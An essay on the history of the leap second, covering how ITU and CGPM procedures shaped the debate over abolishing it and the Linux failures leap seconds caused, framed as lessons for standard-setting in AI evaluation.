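# The leap second dispute and its lessons for AI standards

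## Atomic time, Earth's rotation and the bodies that set world time

Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) is the reference time for the world's clocks. Since 1972, timekeepers have occasionally added a second to it, called a leap second, to keep it close to time based on Earth's rotation. *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒* (罗, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, says that on 15 October 2026 the General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM), the meeting of states that decides on units and reference time scales, resolved to end this practice from 20 May 2027. Governments and technical bodies had argued over the change for more than twenty years. Some of the same governments now want common rules for testing artificial intelligence. They will have to work out how states come to share one binding technical rule, and the leap second dispute bears on that question.

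### Three time scales

International Atomic Time (TAI) is a continuous count of seconds that began on 1 January 1958. In 1967 the CGPM defined the second as 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation corresponding to a particular change of state in a caesium atom, a definition that does not depend on the length of a day. Laboratories in many countries run atomic clocks and send their readings to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), outside Paris, which combines them into one scale. TAI has no corrections to match astronomical time.

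Universal time is a family of time scales based on the Earth's rotation. UT0 comes directly from observations of the sky. UT1 corrects UT0 for small movements of the Earth relative to its axis, and UT2 also smooths out a seasonal change in the speed of rotation. The leap second rule uses UT1 because it corresponds directly to the Earth's rotation angle at a given moment, which navigators taking star sights and astronomers pointing telescopes need to know.

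Atomic time and time based on Earth's rotation drift apart. For most of the time since 1972, the day has lasted a millisecond or two more than 86,400 atomic seconds, and two milliseconds a day adds up to about 0.7 seconds a year. The excess also varies in ways that geophysicists can only partly predict, so nobody can produce a table of future leap seconds as they can for leap years.

UTC is a compromise between TAI and UT1. It runs at the same rate as TAI but differs from it by a whole number of seconds, which timekeepers change when UT1 has drifted too far from UTC. The difference was 10 seconds when the system began in 1972. Since January 2017, after 27 leap seconds, it has stood at 37 seconds, according to *IERS Announces No Leap Second Will Be Added in June 2026*, speckx's summary of an official bulletin.

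### The 0.9-second rule

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, sets out the rule in *Standard-frequency and time-signal emissions* (2002), which specialists call Recommendation TF.460-6. The ITU issued the first version in 1970 for radio stations that broadcast time signals, citing among other reasons a "continuing need" to make universal time immediately available to within a tenth of a second. Someone at sea with a radio receiver could then get atomic time and Earth time from the same broadcast.

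The International Earth Rotation and Reference Systems Service (IERS) tracks how the planet turns and calculates the gap between Earth time and world time, UT1−UTC. This gap should not exceed 0.9 seconds in either direction. When the IERS expects it to get close, it picks a date for a leap second, which has to be the last second of a month. The first choice is the end of June or December, and the second is the end of March or September. All 27 leap seconds so far have fallen in June or December. The recommendation asks for at least eight weeks' notice, but the IERS issues a bulletin every six months whether or not a leap second is coming, so users normally have nearly half a year to prepare.

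The most recent leap second came at the end of 2016. During it, UTC clocks showed a reading that no ordinary minute contains:

| UTC | TAI |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2016, 23:59:59 | 1 January 2017, 00:00:35 |
| 31 December 2016, 23:59:60 | 1 January 2017, 00:00:36 |
| 1 January 2017, 00:00:00 | 1 January 2017, 00:00:37 |

UTC was 36 seconds behind TAI in the first row and 37 seconds behind in the last. An event six-tenths of the way through the extra second has the time 23:59:60.6 and still belongs to the old day and the old year. The extra second changed UT1−UTC from about −0.4 seconds to about +0.6. The IERS added it before the gap reached 0.9 seconds because, with two preferred dates a year, it has to act early. Adding a second early leaves UTC behind Earth time for a while, instead of ahead of it.

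The same text also allows for a negative leap second, which has never been used. If the Earth rotated quickly for long enough, the IERS could order one, and clocks would go directly from 23:59:58 to 00:00:00.

The limit of 0.9 seconds comes partly from how the stations were to broadcast the gap. ITU has them round it to the nearest tenth of a second and signal it by stressing some of the pulses that mark the seconds. Stressing the first five pulses after the start of the minute means +0.5 seconds, and stressing the ninth and tenth means −0.2. The code has eight pulses for positive values and eight for negative ones, so it cannot express more than 0.8 seconds either way. The extra tenth in the limit is a margin in case the Earth's rotation changes unexpectedly. A code like this would not work for a gap of up to 3,600 seconds, the limit in the October 2026 resolution.

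### How the ITU makes decisions

The IERS chooses the date of each leap second under the existing rule, without a vote by states. Changes to the rule itself go through ITU-R, the ITU's radio branch. A working party of specialists drafts a text, a study group adopts it, and the member states approve it, either by correspondence or at a Radiocommunication Assembly. Companies can join the ITU and contribute to the studies, but only member states can vote, as the ITU has restated in a resolution on observers. The ITU's constitution gives each state one vote.

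ITU's *Working methods for the Radiocommunication Assembly, the Radiocommunication Study Groups* (2023) sets out the procedures for each level. It uses "consensus" in the usual United Nations sense of general agreement without a vote and "in the absence of any formal objection". Working parties normally proceed by consensus. If they have exhausted every effort to reach it, they may still send a draft upward, and an objecting state can attach a short statement under its own name.

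A study group can adopt a draft recommendation only if no member state's delegation opposes it. If a delegation objects, the chair must consult it and try to resolve the objection. If this fails, the state must give its reasons in writing, and the draft goes back to the working party. If the study group has no further meeting before the next assembly, the chair normally forwards the draft to the assembly with an account of the disagreement and invites the states to make every effort to settle it by consensus.

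Approval is easier than adoption. The ITU asks all member states for their view and gives them two months. The text passes if at least 70 percent of those who reply are in favour, and it passes too if nobody replies at all. So a draft can survive opposition from nearly a third of the respondents at the last stage, while a single government can hold it up at the stage before. A state that dislikes a change has its best chance in the study group, where it needs no allies and where the only price of an objection is a written explanation. (The ITU has revised these working methods every few years, most recently in 2023, so the details were not identical throughout the leap second dispute.)

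In principle, an assembly can break such a deadlock by voting under ITU's *General Rules of Conferences, Assemblies and Meetings of the Union*. More than half of the accredited delegations with voting rights must be present or represented. A majority is more than half of the delegations voting for or against, so abstentions do not count towards it and a tie defeats the proposal. If abstentions make up more than half of all the votes, the meeting must postpone the matter to a later session, where abstentions are disregarded.

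If 30 of 100 delegations vote in favour of a proposal, 19 vote against and 51 abstain, the assembly must postpone it, even though a clear majority of those who took a side supported it. If the delegations vote the same way at the later session, the proposal passes by 30 to 19. The postponement gives undecided governments time to decide and also gives opponents more time.

The World Radiocommunication Conference (WRC) follows the same voting rules, but it revises a binding treaty on the use of radio, the Radio Regulations. Its texts become final after a second reading in the full meeting (the plenary), and the delegates then sign them. ITU rules bar a plenary from voting twice on the same proposal unless a majority of the states entitled to vote ask for it. They must ask at least a full day after the first vote, except on the last day of a conference. The conferences are usually three or four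 years apart, so a proposal that fails or that the delegates postpone can wait years to be considered again.

### The bodies of the Metre Convention

The CGPM belongs to a separate and much smaller organisation. The states that signed the Metre Convention in 1875 wanted "the international unification and improvement of the metric system", according to the preamble as quoted by BIPM. The convention had 64 member states in 2025, according to *RoPs of the CGPM*, a presentation on new rules of procedure (Richard, 2025). The ITU has more than 190 member states.

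Article 3 of the convention, in the translation published by BIPM (2026), puts the bureau under the "exclusive direction and supervision" of the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), and puts the committee under the CGPM. The BIPM's staff compute UTC. The CGPM elects the CIPM's eighteen members by secret ballot. The committee prepares the conference's decisions and makes its own by majority, with the president's vote breaking a tie. On time it takes advice from the Consultative Committee for Time and Frequency (CCTF), a group of experts from national laboratories and scientific bodies, which can propose changes but cannot make them. The CCTF proposed the date of 20 May 2027, CIPM (2026) endorsed it in March as an amendment to a draft resolution, and the CGPM adopted the resolution in October.

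The conference meets only every four to six years. BIPM's *Special Procedure regulating the conduct of the 28th meeting of the CGPM*, which the states had to approve at the opening session, set out the decision rule for the 2026 meeting. The president was to seek consensus first and, if that proved impossible, to call on each state in turn for its vote. BIPM describes consensus as "the absence of sustained opposition", and the president tests for it by asking the heads of delegation to raise a hand for, against or in abstention. On the ordinary reading of those words, a government can register its disagreement and still let the decision through, whereas doing so in an ITU study group would block the text.

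The special procedure did not state what majority a roll-call vote needs. Under the draft rules that Richard presented in October 2025, the budget needs unanimity, or at least no votes against, and everything else needs only a majority of the states voting. The CGPM adopted its new rules as Resolution 7 at the 2026 meeting, but the plan was for them to take effect only after the meeting closed. The rules are not legally binding. During the consultation, states asked for wording that made this even clearer, and the drafters agreed to replace "shall" with "will" or "should". Only 14 of the 64 member states had replied to the consultation.

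The ITU published the definition of UTC and the leap second rule, while the BIPM, which answers to the CIPM and the CGPM, produced UTC. A state that belonged to both organisations could pursue its aims in either, but their rules differed on how much an objection counted.

### How a voluntary text comes to bind

ITU recommendations are advisory, and TF.460-6 uses "should" where a law would use "must", even for the 0.9-second limit. Yet practically every country has kept time by it for half a century, and three mechanisms help explain why.

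ITU lists the 2002 version of the leap second rule, TF.460-6, as in force and as incorporated by reference in the Radio Regulations, which are a treaty. The reference is to that version only, so a later version does not enter the treaty automatically. Each assembly must send the next WRC a list of the incorporated recommendations that have changed, and the WRC can then decide whether to update the treaty. States cannot adopt and approve such texts in a single round of correspondence, and a study group cannot change even their cross-references as an editorial matter. Incorporation gives the leap second rule legal weight but makes it harder to change. The Radio Regulations govern radio services, so they do not apply directly to a bank's computers or a town hall clock.

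National law can adopt the text, but countries differ in whether their laws refer to UTC. In 2007 the United States Congress replaced mean solar time with UTC as the basis of the country's time zones. The statute describes UTC as the scale maintained through the CGPM, and lets the Secretary of Commerce, together with the Secretary of the Navy, interpret or modify it for the United States. A change by the CGPM therefore takes effect in American law without a new act, unless those two officials intervene. Britain's Interpretation Act of 1978 still refers to Greenwich mean time, historically a solar scale, although British clocks follow UTC. The European Union uses a variant of legal adoption, in which companies that follow its harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the law.

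The remaining mechanism is reliance, which needs no legal instrument. When enough systems depend on a rule, anyone who departs from it has to deal with the resulting problems alone. In a text for the 2015 WRC, ITU called UTC the standard reference "for all practical timekeeping in the modern world". Power grids, telephone networks and transport systems all need synchronised clocks, and an operator that skipped a leap second on its own would be a second out from everyone it exchanged data with. A system can keep a different time if it tells others how to convert to UTC, which remains the common reference. The American satellite navigation system GPS, for example, keeps an internal time without leap seconds, and its satellites broadcast the difference from UTC so that receivers can correct for it.

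Reliance is probably the strongest of the three for UTC. It explains why British and American clocks agree even though the two countries' statutes differ, and why computers that no radio treaty covers still count leap seconds. It also explains much of the difficulty of reform, because equipment built around the old rule does not change when a conference passes a resolution.

The CGPM has little direct power over the people who use UTC, but Article 3 gives it authority over the people who produce it. If the BIPM publishes UTC without leap seconds, everyone who takes their time from the BIPM will receive that version, whatever their own law calls it. The CGPM could not rewrite the Radio Regulations, however, and needed the ITU to do that.

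### What a standard for an AI evaluation would contain

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, and developers and governments use the results to judge the risk it poses. A standard for an evaluation would have to fix the task, the conditions (which tools the model may use, how long it has and how many attempts count), the scoring method, and the consequence of a given result, such as delaying the model's release. The leap second recommendation fixes the equivalent points in a few pages. The IERS determines UT1−UTC, the limit is 0.9 seconds, and a second is added or removed at the end of a month to stay within it.

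## The proposal to end leap seconds and its two postponements, 1999 to 2015

By the late 1990s, some timekeeping specialists wanted to change the leap second rule. In November 1999, Dennis McCarthy of the US Naval Observatory and William Klepczynski, later an analyst at the State Department, discussed a change in the magazine *GPS World*. They mainly wanted to keep satellite navigation, newer radio systems and civil clocks on compatible times. The director of the BIPM wrote to the ITU about the future of UTC, and in October 2000 Working Party 7A, the ITU-R group responsible for time signals, opened a study. The group had until 2002 to determine which time scales navigation, telecommunications and civil life needed, how far UTC could drift from UT1, and whether leap seconds satisfied users.

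### The leap hour

The working party gave the study to a small group under Ronald Beard of the US Naval Research Laboratory. The group's first report, ITU's *UTC Time Scale* (2001), records very little outside interest. The ITU had written to eleven scientific and transport organisations, and none sent preliminary comments, although the letter brought the group three more members. Nine people attended the group's meeting in Geneva in May 2001, four of whom worked for American institutions.

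*UTC Timekeeping in the Future*, which Seidelmann and Seago wrote soon after the ITU's 2012 assembly, recounts that by 2002 the group had nonetheless "converged to the opinion" that leap seconds should stop. The group presented this view at a colloquium in Turin in May 2003 and offered an occasional leap hour instead, to reassure countries whose laws tied time to the Sun. The participants did not accept the proposal. According to *UTC redefinition or change* (Seidelmann, 2005), they agreed to make no recommendation to change UTC and did not want leap hours. They also agreed that a time scale not linked to the Earth's rotation should not have "Universal Time" in its name, and that any change should wait until a distant date such as 2022.

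The United States proposed the leap hour all the same, in a paper to Working Party 7A dated 1 September 2004. The proposal, as summarised in *The Future of UTC Leap Seconds* (Gambis, 2005), would keep the name UTC but end leap seconds from 21 December 2007 and let UT1−UTC grow to one hour. (The CGPM adopted the same limit in October 2026.) Under the proposal, the IERS would announce any correction, with its details, at least five years ahead. The British delegation objected at the October 2004 meetings in Geneva, and the proposal failed.

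Many users of UTC knew nothing of this until 5 July 2005, when Gambis, who ran the IERS office in Paris that announces leap seconds, emailed his subscribers and urged them to contact their national delegations. Later that month, Winstein reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Why the U.S. Wants To End the Link Between Time and Sun* that American officials still regarded the proposal as secret. Wayne Hanson, the head of the American delegation, said through a spokeswoman that it was a private matter internal to the ITU. In September the Royal Astronomical Society's *RAS Statement On The Proposed Abolition Of Leap Seconds* (2005) called on the ITU to shelve the plan and hold a public debate first.

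The Americans revised their text that month. Hanson (2005), in *Proposed Revised Recommendation ITU-R TF.460-6*, dropped the 2007 date and gave users five years from adoption to prepare. He argued that the public would not notice a leap hour because people were already used to changing the clocks for summer time. He expected the first leap hour around the year 2600, although a note at the end of his draft put it thousands of years away. After a State Department review, the United States did not submit this draft, according to *2005 Proposal ITU-R WP 7A from the US*, a Lick Observatory page by the programmer Steve Allen, who opposed the change. Other delegations submitted their own versions.

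Working Party 7A therefore still had a one-hour limit to discuss in November 2005. According to ITU's *The Future of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and the Leap Second* (2005), it decided that it needed more time "to build consensus" and that the leap second due that December would be a chance to document problems. *Commission 31*, a report for the International Astronomical Union by Matsakis, Defraigne and colleagues (2007), called the proposal the "most intensely discussed and controversial issue in time keeping".

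Even supporters of the proposal did not necessarily expect a leap hour to happen. Allen (2005), in *ITU Meeting last year*, called it "clearly an artifice", because nobody could expect people five centuries later to respect an ITU recommendation. Kamp (2005), a software developer replying on the same mailing list in *Leap-second scare stories*, saw this as an advantage: "we have 500 years to come up with a better idea". Allen thought the leap hour was included for legal reasons. American law still based time zones on mean solar time, so officials could hardly propose a UTC with no link to the Sun. Congress removed that obstacle in 2007. Working Party 7A eventually dropped the leap hour, which left only a proposal to end leap seconds.

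### The other options

In *The IAU Resolutions on Astronomical Reference Systems, Time Scales, and Earth Rotation*, a guide for the US Naval Observatory, Kaplan (2005) listed the alternatives and concluded that none was ideal, "including the status quo".

| Option | Effect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Larger tolerance | UTC could drift by 10 or 100 seconds before a correction | Corrections would be bigger, and engineers would have less practice with them |
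| Corrections on fixed dates | Everyone would know the date years ahead | The size would vary, and some corrections would be of several seconds |
| TAI for technical uses | UTC would stay as it was | TAI had no broadcast service of its own |
| No corrections | UTC would run on without interruption | Software and laws that assume a link with the Sun would need to change |
| A longer second | Atomic time would match the present length of the day | Physical quantities that depend on the second would change their values |

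Beard's group had also considered keeping leap seconds and giving users a better handbook and earlier warnings, which might have avoided a major change. The group thought a new definition of the second was very unlikely.

Few people defended the intermediate options. Like abolition, a tolerance of 10 or 100 seconds would break every program that relied on a gap of less than 0.9 seconds, but programmers would still have to handle corrections. Seidelmann and Seago wrote that rare, large adjustments had "all of the drawbacks of the current definition and none of the benefits". Most of the argument was therefore between keeping leap seconds and abolishing them.

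### The case for ending leap seconds

Supporters first argued that leap seconds caused software to fail. Programmers who had never heard of leap seconds wrote code that did not allow for a 61st second in a minute. Winstein collected several examples of failures. On 1 January 1996 a leap second crashed computers at Associated Press Radio, which began broadcasting the wrong programmes. In 1997 an error in sending a leap second to Russia's navigation satellites disabled the system for 20 hours. In 2003 some Motorola receivers briefly showed the time as half past 62 because of a bug. Klepczynski told Winstein that "safety of life" was at stake, because a similar fault could one day shut down air traffic control. Allen replied that if a one-second error could make two planes collide, the navigation system had worse problems than leap seconds.

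Supporters also argued that if UTC had no leap seconds, designers would have no reason to invent rival time scales. Each new leap second widened the difference between UTC and GPS time, from 13 seconds in 2000 to 15 in 2011. Anyone who confused the two would be wrong by that amount, and every new satellite system or network with its own time scale created another chance of confusion. Banks and exchanges were also beginning to need synchronised time stamps.

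At first there was little evidence that action was urgent. After the leap second of December 2005, the ITU asked laboratories, satellite agencies and network engineers what had gone wrong. It received few replies, and most of the problems were "only minor anomalies" in GPS equipment and network time servers. One operator had shut down a computer network an hour before the leap second and restarted it an hour afterwards. Opponents of the proposal took this as proof that people could cope, although it meant two hours without the network. Supporters had stronger examples after June 2012, when a leap second disrupted computer systems at several companies. In 2014 Demetrios Matsakis of the US Naval Observatory argued that it was unrealistic to expect programmers to handle an event that made time appear to run backwards and that most of them did not know existed.

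### The objections and the replies

Gambis told Winstein, "I think time should follow the Earth," and many opponents objected to the proposal for that reason alone. Felicitas Arias, who headed the BIPM's time department, answered that nobody would notice the difference. Without leap seconds, clocks would drift from the Sun by about a minute in 60 to 90 years. Sundials already differ from clocks by up to 16 minutes at some times of year, summer time adds an hour, and in some very wide time zones clocks differ from the Sun by several hours.

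Astronomers had the more practical objection that many telescope-pointing programs used UTC in place of UT1. They could do so because the two were never more than 0.9 seconds apart. The Earth turns through 15 arcseconds in one second, so the error stayed below 14 arcseconds. If the gap grew to a minute, the error would be a quarter of a degree, or half the width of the full Moon. With the same gap, a sailor near the equator who used a sextant and uncorrected UTC would misplace the ship by about 28 kilometres.

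A program can avoid the error by adding the value of UT1−UTC, which the IERS publishes. Finding all the programs that need this correction is the hard part, and nobody knew what that would cost. In a survey in 2000, someone at the Keck Observatory in Hawaii estimated that it would take one programmer a few months. In 2005, Winstein reported a range of $10,000 to $500,000 per facility, while an engineer at the WIYN telescope in Arizona told colleagues to expect $3 million and a long delay.

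Supporters had not calculated the cost of keeping leap seconds either. McCarthy gave Seidelmann part of the explanation. The US Defense Department would have to ask all its commands how a change would affect them, and he saw no point in doing so until the ITU had an official proposal. But the ITU had opened its study to find out what users needed before it proposed anything. Large organisations were waiting for a firm proposal before paying for cost studies, and the people drafting the proposal lacked the information those studies would have provided.

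Opponents also asked why people who disliked leap seconds did not use TAI or GPS time instead. ITU specialists replied that there was no means of distributing TAI and that GPS time was internal to one system. The answer about TAI was not very convincing, because the ITU's own recommendation provides for stations to broadcast the difference between TAI and UTC, which lets any receiver calculate TAI. A better answer is that machines that exchange data need to use the same time scale, and most laws and contracts refer to civil time. If there were two official scales more than 30 seconds apart, some engineers would pick the wrong one.

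Complaints about the process had more substance. In *The Colloquium on Decoupling Civil Timekeeping from Earth Rotation*, Seago, Seaman and Allen (2011) called the process "opaque" and pointed out that the ITU had never finished the survey of user requirements that its own study called for. The Turin colloquium was the only public meeting the ITU had held on the subject in ten years. The ITU sent its drafts only to members, and Kamp, who had seen the American text, could not pass it on. The American government did open its 2005 draft to public comment before deciding not to submit it. The ITU had tried to consult scientific bodies in 2001 and found that hardly any were interested, so secrecy was not the only reason for the lack of debate.

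### Does civil time have to follow the Sun?

Rob Seaman, a software engineer at the US National Optical Astronomy Observatory, thought that both sides had started with solutions instead of the problem. In *Systems Engineering for Civil Timekeeping*, Seaman (2011) distinguishes requirements from specifications. A requirement is part of the problem and holds whatever anyone prefers, while a specification describes one solution. Flight, for example, requires lift but not wings, since a balloon flies without them. Seaman considered it a requirement that civil time closely approximate mean solar time. He considered leap seconds only a specification, which another mechanism could replace.

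He held that engineers must either satisfy a requirement, openly admit that they are not satisfying it and plan for the consequences (he called this a "lien"), or get the people affected to agree that it is not a requirement after all. He thought the leap hour did none of these. An hour is 4,000 times the existing tolerance of 0.9 seconds, and he wrote that to increase a tolerance by three or four orders of magnitude "is not relaxing it ...".

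Whether that follows depends on how closely civil time has to match the Sun, and Arias's examples suggest that everyday life doesn't need a very close match. People who need a match to within a second really need UT1, which the IERS can supply directly. Another of Seaman's requirements, that "there is more than one kind of time", is an argument for giving astronomers a separate service instead of building their needs into every clock.

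His argument is stronger over centuries. Summer time and time zones shift the clock by a fixed amount, whereas the gap between UTC and UT1 would keep growing, and would grow faster as the Earth slows down. Eventually the date would change in daylight. So there does seem to be a requirement that clocks and the Sun keep the same pace on average over a very long period. A limit of an hour could satisfy it if someone actually made the correction, but the American text had no plan for doing so and left the details to the IERS in some future century.

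Leap seconds do not solve the problem permanently either. In *The Future of Time*, Finkleman, Allen and colleagues (2011), who opposed abolition, expected that in a thousand years UTC would need more leap seconds each year than there are months in which to add them. Seaman's distinction therefore does not settle the dispute in favour of the existing rule. But in 2011 supporters of abolition had neither a plan for a distant correction nor broad agreement that nobody needed one, and they owed the ITU's members one or the other.

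### Surveys and the planned postal vote

Both sides could cite surveys. In 2000 a working group of the International Union of Radio Science received more than 200 replies to a questionnaire. About half the respondents opposed a change, a quarter favoured one and a quarter were indifferent. In 2002 Gambis found that 90 percent of the subscribers to his bulletins on the Earth's rotation were content with leap seconds. Neither sample was representative. The working group was looking for systems that a change would damage, deliberately gave no arguments in favour of one, and warned that its sample was biased and included too few computer programmers. Gambis's subscribers already followed the Earth's rotation closely enough to want bulletins about it.

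The ITU surveyed governments in 2010 and 2011 and got the opposite result. Thirteen states favoured a change and three opposed it. But only 16 of the ITU's 192 member states replied.

The survey result of 13 out of 16 in favor, or 81 percent, would have comfortably passed a vote by correspondence, where the threshold was 70 percent. Supporters had planned such a vote. In September 2007, a meeting of civil GPS users in Texas heard that Working Party 7A would send its draft to its parent body, Study Group 7, in April 2008, and that member states would vote by post later that year. The timetable slipped, and the study group was still considering the draft in October 2010. It had to adopt the text before any postal vote, and the three governments that answered no in the survey were more than enough to block adoption.

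The low response could also be interpreted in different ways. Seidelmann and Seago complained that the ITU's study groups took scientific organisations' silence to mean that they had no concerns. The two writers thought it normally meant that an organisation was content with the existing rule or that its members disagreed. It may often have meant only that a government or society had no expert on the subject.

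### The 2012 assembly

Study Group 7 never reached consensus, but it sent the draft to the Radiocommunication Assembly on the grounds that nobody had raised a technical objection related to radio. The draft, ITU (2011), would have ended leap seconds on 1 January five years after approval, which in practice meant the start of 2018. The study group had not counted objections about law, astronomy or the Sun as technical, but the governments at the assembly were free to consider them.

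Delegates from 102 countries attended the assembly in Geneva from 16 to 20 January 2012, according to ITU's *New milestones reached in radiocommunications* (2012). The assembly's chairman, Alan Jamieson of New Zealand, suggested that they were evenly divided among those in favour, those against and those undecided. He did not hold a decisive vote, but announced that the proposal was "not approved", as The Local reported, and would go back to Study Group 7. ITU (2012) said the delay was meant to ensure that further studies had "fully addressed" all the technical options.

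If the 102 countries had split exactly into thirds and voted, they would have tied 34 to 34, which defeats a proposal under ITU rules. One more vote in favour would have passed it with the support of just over a third of the countries in the room. That might have been worse than a delay, because a large minority of governments could have ignored the new text and kept adding leap seconds. The world would then have had two civil times, one second apart at first and further apart with each new leap second.

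The World Radiocommunication Conference that followed the assembly put the question on the agenda for the 2015 conference and called for studies of a continuous time scale, "whether by the modification of coordinated universal time (UTC) or some other method".

### Where governments stood

The United States had wanted to end leap seconds since 2004, and at the assembly it argued that they caused problems for communication and navigation. American institutions had not all supported the idea. Officials from across the Defense Department discussed it by telephone in May 2003 and concluded that they could not support it, and Seidelmann understood that the office in charge of GPS was not asking for a change either.

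BBC's *Leap second decision is postponed* lists Japan, Italy, Mexico and France as supporters of the American position in 2012. Japan had a particular reason to dislike leap seconds, which occur at midnight UTC, or nine in the morning in Tokyo. A leap second at the end of December falls on New Year's Day in Japan, when markets are closed, but one at the end of June can fall at the start of a working day. At a regional meeting in February 2015, Japanese and Australian specialists both raised the risk to financial markets. France supported abolition even though Gambis, at the Paris Observatory, had led the campaign against it.

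Britain led the opposition. Its legal time is still Greenwich mean time, and McCarthy had heard unofficially that British officials wanted to avoid the expense of new legislation. Politics mattered as well. The science minister, Lord Sainsbury, decided to oppose the American proposal in April 2005, during a general election campaign. Peter Whibberley, who represented Britain at the ITU, told Winstein that the issue "could have been used to attack the government", because people were sensitive about Greenwich time and connected it with their feelings about Europe. In 2012 the British delegation spoke of the long-term consequences of losing the leap second. Germany and Canada also wanted to keep it, according to the BBC. (An earlier version of the BBC's report, which several blogs copied, wrongly put Canada on the American side.)

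Russia, Nigeria and Turkey were among the countries that asked for more study in 2012. The operators of Russia's satellite navigation system, which follows UTC and its leap seconds, had written to Beard's group years earlier to oppose any change. In April 2012 Russia asked Study Group 7 to have Working Party 7A consider meeting twice a year, keep outside organisations and absent governments informed, and look at the effects on society and at alternatives such as a leap minute. Russia repeated the conference's list of eleven organisations to inform. Seidelmann and Seago noticed that none of them specialised in software or computing, although most of the known failures had been in software.

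China changed its position between the two meetings. In 2011 Chunhao Han, a timekeeping specialist in Beijing, said that China had not decided how to vote, and that some Chinese scholars wanted to preserve the link between civil time and the sky because of Chinese tradition. Han later told a workshop of the ITU and the BIPM that he favoured ending leap seconds, and he and other Chinese specialists expressed the same view at a scientific congress in 2014. On 10 February 2015, at the regional meeting where the Japanese and Australians spoke about markets, he said that China now supported abolition, as did Australia, Japan and South Korea. The sequence suggests that the specialists changed their minds first and the government followed, although Han had said that his earlier support was a personal view.

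### The 2015 conference and the effect of consensus

In the spring of 2015, a preparatory meeting narrowed the options for the World Radiocommunication Conference to four methods. These ranged from ending leap seconds to keeping the current rule, and included broadcasting a continuous time scale alongside an unchanged UTC. The conference met in Geneva that November but could not agree whether the leap second's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, according to Nature's *Leap-second decision delayed by eight years* (2015). The conference asked for more studies and a report to the 2023 conference. ITU's *Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) to retain "leap second"* said that UTC would continue until then as the 2002 recommendation described it.

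Supporters of change needed agreement in the working party, in the study group and then among governments, and the existing rule stayed in force if opponents prevented agreement at any one of these stages. Opponents did not have to show that leap seconds were the best solution, or even agree on what they wanted. Britain wanted to protect Greenwich time, astronomers wanted to protect their software, and Russia asked for more research, but all three positions helped keep the existing rule in place.

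In 2004 one delegation's objection was enough to hold up the proposal. By 2012 the study group had let the draft through without consensus, but about two-thirds of the governments at the assembly either opposed the change or were undecided, so a simple majority rule might not have produced a different result. The consensus rule had its greatest effect earlier, when it kept the proposal among specialists for more than seven years after the first British objection. During that time most governments had no formal proposal to consider and little reason to form a view.

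Postponement gave them little more reason. The ITU was already a decade past its 2002 deadline when the 2012 assembly asked for further studies, and three years of those studies had not settled the costs. The new deadline was eight years away, and in the meantime the IERS kept applying the old rule, adding another leap second at the end of 2016.

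## Computer failures and company workarounds, 2008 to 2022

The IERS added four leap seconds from the end of 2008 to the end of 2016, while the ITU was still studying whether to abolish them. All four caused software faults. Engineers published detailed accounts of several of these faults, which help show how much the leap second rule was to blame and how much the software was.

### A second without a number

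Most computers store the time as one number, the count of seconds since the start of 1970. This count, Unix time, follows a technical standard under which every day has exactly 86,400 seconds. A program can therefore find the date with a simple division, but no number is left for 23:59:60. Linux, the operating system on many internet servers, gets round this by setting its clock back when the leap second starts and counting the last second of the day again. At the end of 2016 a Linux clock ran like this:

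| UTC | Seconds elapsed | Unix time |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2016, 23:59:59.0 | 0.0 | 1483228799.0 |
| 31 December 2016, 23:59:59.9 | 0.9 | 1483228799.9 |
| 31 December 2016, 23:59:60.1 | 1.1 | 1483228799.1 |
| 31 December 2016, 23:59:60.9 | 1.9 | 1483228799.9 |
| 1 January 2017, 00:00:00.0 | 2.0 | 1483228800.0 |

Some systems handle a leap second by repeating the Unix time of the day's last second. A task that starts at 23:59:59.9 and ends at 23:59:60.1 takes 0.2 seconds, but a program that subtracts the starting Unix time from the ending one gets −0.8. Two events a full second apart, at 23:59:59.9 and 23:59:60.9, get the same time stamp, so their order can't be determined from the stamps. Other systems repeat the first second of the new day instead, so two machines can disagree by a second even when both are working as designed.

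APNIC Labs' *A Postscript to the Leap Second* suggests that Unix time's two goals, giving the date and measuring how long something took, can conflict. Most operating systems offer a separate "monotonic" clock, which only counts forwards, for measuring durations. Many programmers used the ordinary clock anyway, because it almost always gave the right answer.

Programming languages also hide the problem. In *Look Before You Leap*, a message about the time functions he wrote for Java, Colebourne (2015) explained that developers "prefer the fiction" of a day that always has 86,400 seconds. He felt he had to give them a day in which second 60 never occurs. In a 2016 post quoted in Slashdot's *Google's New Public NTP Servers Provide Smeared Time*, Google wrote that no common operating system could handle a 61-second minute.

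### The Linux faults of 2008 and 2012

At the end of 2008, some Linux machines froze at midnight. *Leaping Seconds* (Huston, 2012) traces the fault to the kernel, the core of the operating system. To apply the leap second, the kernel locked the clock so that nothing else could use it, then wrote a message to the system log. Writing the message sometimes meant waking the logging program, and to schedule that program the kernel had to read the time. The machine froze because the kernel could not read the clock while it was locked, and would not unlock it until the message was written.

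In *Bug*, a message to the kernel developers, Vepstas (2009) counted 53 such crashes among 31 users. He left out the many people who reported that their machines had kept running, so his count shows that the fault was real but not how common it was. Developers fixed that fault, but the next leap second, on 30 June 2012, exposed a different one.

The kernel uses high-resolution timers to wake programs after short waits. According to Stultz (2012), in *Fix for leapsecond caused hrtimer/futex issue (updated)*, the kernel applied the leap second to its main clock without updating these timers, which left them a second ahead. If a program requested a half-second wait, the timers woke it immediately because they were already past the end time. Many programs then requested another wait, repeating this as fast as the processor allowed. The mismatch could last indefinitely unless something else made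 the kernel update the timers.

The discussion site Reddit was unavailable for 30 to 40 minutes, according to Meta's *It's time to leave the leap second in the past* (2022). Huston lists LinkedIn, Foursquare and Yelp among the other services affected, and mentions an Australian provider whose network switches seized up over the following two hours.

Administrators found they could stop the problem by setting a machine's clock to the time it already showed. This worked because the command also updated the timers. John Stultz, a kernel developer at IBM, wrote a permanent fix. He triggered an artificial leap second on his machine, reproduced the overload with an email program, and reported that his first patch prevented it. He could not reproduce the complete freezes some users had described. His revised patches of 10 July added the missing update and closed a brief gap in which the timers could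 combine the new time with an old correction.

Until 2007, the kernel had contained the update that Stultz added. Developers removed it because running it at that point could freeze the machine, so the 2012 failure was partly a side effect of an earlier repair to the leap second code. Stultz's version delayed the update until it was safe to run. *Leaping seconds and looping servers* (Hutchings, 2012) lists another fault, which could make a machine hang when it received notice of a coming leap second. Developers had fixed that fault shortly before June 2012.

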